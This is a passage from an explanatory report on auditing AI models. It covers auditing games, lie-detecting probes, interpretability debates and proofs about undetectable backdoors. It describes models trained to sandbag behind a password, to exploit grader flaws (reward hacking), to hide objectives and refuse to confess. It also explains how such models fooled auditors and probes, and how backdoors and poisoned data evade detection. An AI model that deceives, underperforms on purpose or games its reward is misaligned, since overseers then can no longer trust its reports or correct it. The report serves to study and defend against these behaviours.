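The legal question is whether the applicant's race caused the decision, not whether a particular direction or unit in the model did. If race affects the decision through two pathways, and either alone would produce the same decision, neither pathway is a but-for cause, but race still is. A claimant can therefore win without identifying any mechanism. If she relies on evidence from the model's internals, that evidence has to connect the direction to the decision about her, because an average effect over 1,000 CVs doesn't show what happened to hers.

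A but-for test also misses a cause when two reasons are each enough to produce the decision. Suppose a model would reject an applicant because of her race and would also reject her because she lacks a required licence. Changing only her race would not change the decision, so the test would not count race as a cause. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, also allows a claim if race was "a motivating factor". An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway can avoid damages, though a court can still order it to stop. Some other laws, including the federal ban on age discrimination in employment, require but-for causation. It is unclear how courts will apply the idea of a motive to a model's activations.

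### Acting on weaker evidence

A regulator might reasonably object that all this takes too long. Regulators can ask a developer for documents without first winning a lawsuit, and a dangerous model could do serious harm while auditors repeat their experiments. If there is a 15% chance that a model hides an ability to help with biological weapons, delaying its release by a week for further tests seems worthwhile. The law sometimes allows such delays. For example, the European Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases.

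This is a good argument for acting early, but the regulator still has to know how weak the evidence is. If she delayed every model that failed the test in the earlier example, she would delay 495 harmless models to catch 90 dangerous ones. That might justify a week's delay, but it probably wouldn't justify banning all 585. And if she ordered developers to remove a direction that their models didn't use, the dangerous behaviour would remain and everyone might believe it had gone.

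The evidence a regulator needs should depend on how drastic the action is and how easily she can reverse it. An association stronger than in the random controls is enough to justify questions and more tests. Evidence that particular units are necessary or sufficient for a behavior, with controls for specificity, could support a temporary restriction if the possible harm is severe. For a large fine or a permanent ban that relies on a causal claim about the internals, she should want a stable result that a second party has confirmed. She may not need the causal claim, because a model that reliably gives instructions for a weapon is dangerous whichever of its units are responsible.

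## Experiments that measure whether auditors find what is hidden

To find out how often an audit catches a hidden behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know, so they train a behaviour into a model on purpose. In an auditing game, they give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is and test whether the auditors can find it.

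### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

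This seems to favour access to internals, but the successful team also had the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues say the game inspired their way of teaching a model a behaviour, which is to train it on documents that describe the behaviour. An auditor who can search such documents may read about the behaviour without interpreting any activations, so the comparison can't show whether the internals or the training data helped more. Only one team was limited to queries, so a lack of skill or luck could also explain its failure.

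A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can play it repeatedly, since researchers can start each run with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that audit models automatically, and in tests they uncovered a planted goal.

The four teams examined a model that did contain something hidden, so their game couldn't measure how often auditors wrongly flag a harmless model. Measuring that requires testing auditors on harmless models as well.

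### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging if it conceals its abilities, for example by deliberately failing a test of whether it can help with cyberattacks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that these models still had the abilities being tested. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to provoke false alarms.

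A blue team of three or four people had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. It had the weights of all five, plus a small harmless model, Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had 80 more and could also fine-tune the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model.

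| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Harmless, a padded copy of the small model | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

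The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, so it would probably have done better by guessing at random. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the rules for winning, but exaggeration doesn't explain why it trusted Cedar and suspected all three harmless models.

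Cedar fooled the auditors because it made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. The red team had trained it to match the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gives to possible next words. By contrast, normal behaviour in the harmless models looked suspicious. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's answers to science questions noticed that 49.9% were correct and suggested that the model was aiming for 50%. Yew was the comparison model with extra layers that do nothing, but the auditors had expected a larger model to do better and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. They also tried prompts meant to bring out hidden ability, but these improved Yew's scores more than Cedar's.

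The probes did better. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it pretended to be an honest character from those when it pretended to be a dishonest one. The resulting deception scores were high for Cedar on many tests, and no other model had such consistently high scores. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and it had some reason not to:

- Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. The blue team could see this happening but found no clean way to correct for it.
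- Maple's scores were high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. With a larger and more varied set, the difference disappeared.
- Oak's probe didn't work. The team discovered this by telling Oak to underperform and finding that the deception score didn't rise.

These problems arose even though the rules barred the red team from training its models to evade white-box methods. A developer who wanted to cheat could train a model to do so.

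In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct answer from a test and checked how much their scores on that test improved. Cedar improved so much that the team changed its mind about it. Harmless models sometimes improved too, and the team continued to suspect one of them, Baobab, because its score on the science questions rose by 10 percentage points. The team ran out of time before trying this method on Oak with the hacking puzzles, where it would have raised the score by about 35 points.

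In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused none of the three harmless models. In the main game, it accused all three harmless models at first, and two of them after the second phase. Taylor and colleagues can't estimate general error rates from ten models and one blue team. But the difference between the games suggests that the false-alarm rate measured on ordinary models may be far lower than the rate on models designed to confuse the auditor.

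### Secrets that a model won't state

In some experiments, the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The researchers looked for the word with the logit lens, which applies a language model's last step, the one that turns activations into word probabilities, to the activations of an earlier layer. In a model whose secret word was "smile", the probability of that word peaked at around layers 30 to 37.

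In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of method with black-box ones. They trained models to keep three types of secret: a word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the user's gender. A model trained to hide the user's gender, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing that the user was one. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from the output of one method at a time.

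The best methods were black-box. In one, called prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In another, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, because the model had learned to keep secrets only when replying. Both worked more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but much less well for the word. Ordinary chat services may not offer these options, so an auditor might have to ask for them.

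The logit lens and other white-box methods also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations then. An auditor should therefore give the model a task that requires the secret when reading its internals.

In an earlier draft of the study, white-box methods looked much better at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the word and gender models on the secret alone, which biased the models' activations towards it. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage shrank. The way an experimenter plants a secret can therefore affect how well an auditor's method appears to work.

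### AuditBench

AuditBench varies how the hidden behaviours are planted. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each one to Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method used examples of good evasive replies, and the stronger one, KTO, also used examples of confessions to avoid. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

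The training against confession was necessary. Before this training, which used KTO, models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models taught with conversations on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Afterward, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The auditor did 16 runs with each tool on each model. The table gives the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report for several tools.

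| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's messages or continuing plain text, with prompts by the agent | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts by a second AI model | Black-box | 51.6% |
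| Writing the user's messages, with prompts by a second AI model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts by a second AI model | Black-box | 58.0% |

The five white-box tools were two forms of steering, the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features, much as a transcoder does, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. How much the tools helped depended on how the audited model had been trained. On models taught with documents and given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models taught with conversations and given the same training, they made almost no difference. After KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the model had learned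 the behaviour.

The best tool also depended on the training. Having the model continue plain text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models taught with documents, probably because the task resembles their training. On models taught with conversations and trained with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The agent's average success rate on these models was 22.2%, even though it had ten guesses.

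A white-box tool could make a large difference on particular models. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped with another model, which gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. When the agent had this model write the user's messages, some of the users it made up said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

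Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, and found that good evidence often didn't lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for programming competitions in this model, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

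The *AuditBench* experiment tested certain white-box tools with a small model as the investigator, so its results are better evidence of what that agent managed to do with the activations than of what the activations contain. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. One commenter on the announcement took the results as a reason to put less effort into new white-box methods, but also said that researchers hadn't explored much of the possible range. Both views are reasonable.

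### Trading access for data and compute

Auditors' resources differ in more than access. Goyal and colleagues, in their study of November 2026, varied three at once:

- **Access** is how much of the audited model the auditor can observe. It starts with the output and adds hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the layer closest to the output.
- **Data** is the number of queries or transcripts.
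- **Compute** is the size of the auditor's probe, which is a small neural network trained to do the audit.

They trained probes with every combination of the three, 64 times each, and tested them on examples not used in training. They plotted the results with contour lines joining combinations that performed equally well. If one line passes through both a combination with many queries and little access and one with few queries and much access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

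The method needs researchers who already know the right answers and can give a probe any level of access, so a real auditor can't use it during an audit. A better type of probe might do more with the same resources. The maps slightly overstate performance because they show the best of the 64 results on the test data.

Goyal and colleagues applied the method to three tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
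|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different query? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
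| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 weights | 500 to 100,000 weights | 1,200 to 30,000 weights |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | One hidden layer |

Goyal and colleagues measured the average error in the probe's estimates of the fairness gap. With probes of at least 10,000 weights, using more queries reduced this error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, mostly when the auditor had plenty of data but a modest probe. With 100 queries and a large probe, an auditor could estimate the gap quite accurately from the model's predictions alone.

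The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the main difficulty is testing enough people. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of one group and 22% of another, and the auditor compares the selection rates of 50 applicants from each. The standard error of the difference, or how much it typically varies between samples, is about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the 8-point gap she wants to measure. With 5,000 applicants from each group, it falls to about 0.9 points. Access to the model's hidden layers doesn't remove this error, because it comes from which applicants she happened to test. The result supports Cen and Alur's view that an auditor checking a rule about unequal outcomes may need only queries, though Cen is also a co-author of this study.

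**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one query but returns the model's response to another. Suppose an auditor asks a bank's loan-scoring network about an applicant with an income of 2 and debts of 3. The correct activations are A = 1 and B = 4, which give a score of −7 and a refusal. The bank secretly runs the network on someone with an income of 3 and debts of 2, and reports "approved". The auditor can't tell from that answer alone which applicant it is for. If the bank must also hand over the activations from the same run, she gets A = 4 and B = 1, which don't match her query.

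Goyal and colleagues made the swaps hard to detect by choosing a similar query for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. With predictions alone, the probe's AUROC stayed near 0.50, or chance, however much data and compute it had. Averaged over the different amounts of data and compute, the AUROC rose by:

- 0.08 when the probe also received the model's raw score
- 0.06 with the last hidden layer
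- almost nothing with the middle layer
- 0.05 with the first hidden layer

These gains add up to an average of about 0.69. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and still contains details that later layers discard. Using more queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

The probe had to work on models that were not used to train it, without access to their weights. An auditor with the weights could rerun her query, so the experiment matters most when a developer shares some internals but withholds the weights. The experiment also assumes that the activations come from the swapped query, though a developer might fabricate them. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, but they didn't test it.

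For the third task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from a public collection. In the training examples, a system prompt told a language model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

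Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data couldn't fully replace that layer:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Without hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| With one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues report a gain of about 0.17 from extra data without hidden layers, and the first figure follows from this. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

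The pattern varied between models. From the reply text alone, probes reached 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral. Probes for Mistral also kept improving with deeper layers, and for that model more data could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

Detecting lies differs from the other two tasks because the text contains some of the evidence. An auditor may be able to tell from the text that a statement is false, but not whether the model was mistaken or lying. The last layers probably contain more information about that, and earlier layers may have little to add because each layer builds on the one before.

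In negotiations over access, a developer who refuses the full access to activations that Charnock and colleagues' AL3 requires could still offer a single layer near the output, which for these models would bring most of the benefit. An auditor measuring fairness gaps could accept a refusal and ask for more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues want regulators to specify access, data and compute together for each purpose, which seems more useful than a general right to white-box access. But two of their three tasks involve networks with only five inputs, so the exact trade-offs they measured shouldn't be written into a rule.

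### When the lie is of a different kind

The probes' results were much worse on types of lie that they hadn't been trained on. With all the data and full access, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on the original type and 0.67 on new types. Goyal and colleagues tried three:

- A user states a harmful intention, and the model falsely says it doesn't know the answer.
- Under similar pressure, the model chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions.
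- In a game, the model claims the opposite of an established description of itself.

Even with the most data, the probes did no better than guessing on the second type (AUROC 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral). Their AUROC fell least on the third type, by 0.18 for Llama. This supports one explanation that Goyal and colleagues suggest, that the probes partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie. The game's system prompts can also contain such an instruction.

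Extra transcripts slightly lowered the average AUROC on new types of lie, even as the AUROC on the original type kept rising. For the second type, adding hidden layers also lowered the average. Probes that relied on the probabilities of the words in the reply lost less, perhaps because those probabilities contain fewer details specific to one kind of lie.

An auditor who is told that a lie detector has an AUROC of 0.99 should therefore ask which lies it was tested on. Models instructed to lie are easy to produce for training, but auditors worry more about models that lie without being instructed to. A probe that has learned to recognise the instruction could miss their lies.

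### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Tests on planted behaviours probably overstate how well white-box methods work. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the weights of fine-tuned models with those of the original models and finds that the changes responsible for a planted behaviour are concentrated in a few directions. If a behaviour emerged gradually from months of varied training, the changes responsible for it could be spread more widely. An auditor may also have no earlier version of the model without the behaviour to use for comparison.

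Other features probably make black-box methods look better than they are. A reader of Nanda's essay on interpretability, discussed below, pointed out that companies put far more effort into giving commercial models a pleasant manner than researchers put into their experimental models. What a commercial model says may therefore reveal less, and its internals may be more informative by comparison. AuditBench gives this some support, since models trained more strongly not to confess were harder to audit. However, the white-box tools also lost their advantage on those models.

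How hard a behaviour is to detect can also depend on whether someone planted it deliberately. The UK institute's red team trained sandbagging directly into its models, as a dishonest developer might. Taylor and colleagues think real cases could be easier to detect, because a model that came to sandbag by accident might write out its plan in its reasoning, where an auditor could read it. Such cases could also be harder to detect, because the model might adapt to the auditor's methods. For some planted behaviours, there are mathematical proofs that no auditor with limited computing power can find them.

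Auditors therefore can't treat the success rates from these games as the chance that an audit will catch a natural behaviour. The games are more useful for exposing weak methods. If a probe responds to double negatives in a model with a planted behaviour, it will probably do so in a model whose behaviour arose naturally, and an auditor can test for that before relying on the probe.

These experiments measure false alarms the least. AuditBench contains no harmless models, and its scoring doesn't penalise the nine wrong guesses that can accompany a right one, though nine false accusations would be a serious problem in a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the original Llama had quirks of its own, so some "wrong" guesses may have described real behaviour. The sandbagging game did penalise false accusations, but it had only three harmless models, far too few to establish the low false-alarm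 rates an auditor would need if dangerous behaviour is rare.

### The dispute over reliability

Some researchers hope that examining internals will become a diagnostic test that can find problems in an AI model before they affect its behaviour. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for this kind of research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He points out that people currently discover ways around a model's safeguards only by trying them. He suggests that if researchers could look inside models, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has.

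The argument is most attractive for detecting deception, because a deceptive model could give examiners the answers they want, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies models' internals, once accepted this argument but rejected it in 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

Nanda agrees that black-box tests can't be fully trusted, but he thinks people hold them to a stricter standard than interpretability. The best tools for reading internals make errors, and a single unit can help represent many things. Nanda thinks these problems would keep researchers from drawing very confident conclusions even if models never tried to hide anything. He also thinks it is extremely hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, because researchers can't be sure they haven't missed one.

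A reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another answered that, as far as he knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda added that a reconstruction that seems understandable can still carry hidden information in the exact values of its features. A stricter definition of understanding would persuade him more, but he doubts anyone can meet it in practice.

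He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is mostly concerned with future systems far more intelligent than people. He is also unsure how far the field will progress, especially if AI systems start doing the research. Amodei is hopeful about better tools than today's, so poor results with current ones don't prove him wrong.

The experiments support Nanda's doubts about relying on any one method. The best tool on AuditBench, which was black-box, failed in 42% of runs. The lie probes with the best scores in training did no better than chance on one new kind of lie. Neither result would justify certifying that nothing is hidden in a model.

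A test can be useful without being that reliable. Nanda wants auditors to combine imperfect methods that make different errors, including interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. By December 2025, his team had given up trying to understand models completely and was focusing on methods it could test on specific tasks, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

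The sandbagging game illustrates why such a combination could help. Cedar's transcripts and responses to prompts seemed to show no sign of sandbagging, so the probe's high deception scores were the main evidence against it in the first phase. If the blue team had known how often the probe was wrong on comparable models, it could have determined how much weight to give those scores relative to the other evidence.

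## Mathematical limits and guarantees

Auditing games measure how particular auditors did with particular tools, so better auditors might have succeeded where these failed. A mathematical proof can cover every auditor, including those with methods nobody has invented yet, if its assumptions hold. Computer scientists have proved limits on what auditors can find, as well as guarantees about some models, such as a minimum accuracy. Most of these results concern models much simpler than a commercial language model.

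### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could plant a backdoor and then, for a fee, tell applicants which tiny changes, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, will get any application approved. Tests on ordinary applications wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because those applications don't contain the trigger.

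Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company could hide such a backdoor from any auditor with realistic computing power. Their proofs, like most modern cryptography, assume that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

The black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Without the secret key, an auditor who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored version can't find an input on which they differ. Even after seeing working triggers, she can't make new ones.

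The white-box result covers an auditor who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It applies to two simple kinds of model that learn from randomly generated features: random Fourier feature models and networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this in the first kind of model, the auditor would have to solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In the second kind, the problem is similar to finding a small group of people who all know each other in a huge random social network. Researchers believe that no fast method exists for either problem, but they haven't proved it.

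The white-box proof doesn't extend to today's language models, which have many layers. The black-box proof does cover large classifiers, but not against an auditor who reads the weights, because she might notice the added part of the network that checks for a valid signature. For large models, these results therefore support giving auditors access to the internals, although they don't guarantee that the access will be enough.

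Both results also assume that the developer deliberately uses cryptography to hide something. If a model learns to flatter users during training, no secret key hides that tendency, so the proofs don't show that it would be hard to find.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered several defences. Because the white-box backdoor depends on tampered random numbers, the client could supply the numbers and demand proof that the company trained the model correctly. This suits a company that only provides computing power for a standard procedure, but it is much harder to apply to AI developers, who also design the training. The client could instead train the finished model a little more, but the signature-based backdoor can survive that. Adding random noise to each input can disable small triggers, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design larger ones.

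### Backdoors planted through training data

An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor usually can't choose the developer's random numbers. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main threat to the most advanced models. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who teaches a model which inputs count as triggers by adding labelled examples to its training data can't have the advantage that a secret key gives. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

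Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of secret rule. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When learning the rule would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. A company might have these after an incident, if it has collected some of the inputs that set off a backdoor and wants to block others like them. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor usually has no such examples, so Kaneko's result doesn't help her detect a backdoor. The result also doesn't apply when a developer writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

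### Catching the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set the defender an easier task. She doesn't have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, only whether the input in front of her is the trigger. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the distribution of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
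3. The attacker builds a second model that gives a different answer to the trigger but agrees with the honest model on all but a tiny share of inputs, ε.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. She can read the whole model, and has to say which case it is.

The rules require a random trigger because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily. The results are therefore less relevant to criminals who can choose an unusual trigger.

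One defence against a backdoor is to train new models on the suspect model's answers. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million. A random sample of 200,000 inputs has at least an 80% chance of containing none of the changed answers, so a model trained on that sample will probably behave like the model without the backdoor. The defender trains several models on different samples and compares their answers to a given input with the suspect model's answer. If most of them disagree with it, the defender rejects the input.

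With unlimited computing power, this works almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a type of model is, by the largest number of inputs for which such models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If ε isn't that small, no defence is reliable against every attacker.

Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any type of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They also proved that none exists for polynomial-size circuits, which include roughly every program of practical size. The second proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing.

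Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence protects every possible network. This does not rule out an efficient defence for the networks that ordinary training produces.

Reading the model can also be much faster than learning it again, as Christiano and colleagues showed for decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has 1,000 end points, and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a trillion. The trigger then almost always passes through at least 20 questions, while fewer than 0.1% of random inputs to a tree without a backdoor do. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by counting the questions. Nobody has found a similarly simple sign in large language models.

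### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't detect a backdoor in a model may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The paper's method comes from older research on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose an addition program gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 40, and has the program calculate 7 + 40 = 47, then 5 − 40 = −35, then 47 + (−35) = 12. All three steps are right at least 55% of the time. If she repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, she will almost certainly get the right answer, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong and she doesn't know which questions it fails.

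The same idea works for a model if the true answers nearly follow a linear formula. The user can then ask the model about random, typical inputs, which are unlikely to contain a trigger, and use its answers to calculate what the answer to a suspicious input should be. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved versions for polynomial formulas and for some yes-or-no rules, such as those that depend on only a few features of the input. The methods need only black-box access, and anything they assume about the model can be checked directly.

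These techniques rely on the strong assumption that the correct output nearly follows a simple formula. That might be true of a loan applicant's risk of default, but it isn't true of the right reply to a request for legal advice. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

### Companies that change the model or its answers

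A company can also pass an audit with one model and then use another. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this for yes-or-no classifiers. The auditor has black-box access and measures the gap between the rates at which two groups get a "yes". After the audit, the company may switch to any model of the same type, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. Otherwise, the auditor could catch the company by asking the questions again.

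Suppose a hiring tool will assess 500 men and 500 women, and the auditor asks about 50 of each. The tool selects the same number from both groups, so she finds no gap. If the company can use a model that fits any pattern of answers, it can then accept the other 450 men and reject the other 450 women. The gap would be 90 percentage points in favour of men, or it could be 90 points in favour of women. In general, the range of gaps still possible after the audit is

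range = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried).

Here the range is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, where 2 would mean that the audit had ruled out nothing. The formula depends only on the share of each group that the auditor asked about, so no method of choosing people gives her more protection than picking the same number from each group at random.

Real models can't fit every possible pattern. Godinot and colleagues therefore proved a similar result for models that can memorise a large set of arbitrary answers and still be accurate on other inputs, as many large models can. They also measured the range for four types of model on three datasets, auditing 10% of each dataset. The range was generally wider for more flexible models, and it came close to 2 on two of the datasets. Simple linear models left very little room for manipulation on the larger datasets.

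For a language model, a million questions would be a negligible share of all possible inputs, so the range would stay close to 2. But the result is not evidence against using random sampling to measure the gap in a model that stays the same. The auditor can also remove the assumption behind the result, for example by having the company commit to the weights and prove that later answers come from them. Godinot and colleagues wanted to show that regulators need more than black-box access.

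A company that knows which questions come from the auditor can mislead the audit without changing the model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements they found.

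With a classifier, the company could falsify some answers. If an auditor asks about 200 people from each of two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of 1 percentage point. She could include questions to which she already knows the model's true answer, but with 20 of these she would catch the company only about 10% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues propose having the company answer a much larger set of questions. The auditor then looks up the answers she needs with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries of a database someone reads. Since the company doesn't know which answers she reads, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing, which gives the auditor a better chance of noticing.

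### Proving that small changes don't matter

In formal verification, software tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in some set. Most of this work concerns local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the answer.

The loan-scoring network gave an applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 a score of 2. Suppose the bank approves scores above 1 and wants to know whether errors of up to $1,000 in either figure could change its decision. A verifier works through the network with ranges instead of single numbers. Income lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and debts between 1.9 and 2.1, so:

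- A lies between 2 × 2.9 − 2.1 = 3.7 and 2 × 3.1 − 1.9 = 4.3
- B lies between 2 × 1.9 − 3.1 = 0.7 and 2 × 2.1 − 2.9 = 1.3
- the score, A − 2B, lies between 3.7 − 2.6 = 1.1 and 4.3 − 1.4 = 2.9

The bank approves every applicant in this range. The proof covers infinitely many combinations of income and debts, more than any number of queries could test.

The ranges are exact in this case, but they are often too wide. If the network's output were A + B, the same method would give a range from 4.4 to 5.6. The true range is 4.8 to 5.2, because A and B can't both be at their lowest, or both at their highest, for the same applicant. In a network with many layers, each layer can widen the ranges further, until the final one is too wide to prove anything. Verifiers limit this widening with more careful methods, which require more computation.

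Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to finalize their settings before seeing the final tests.

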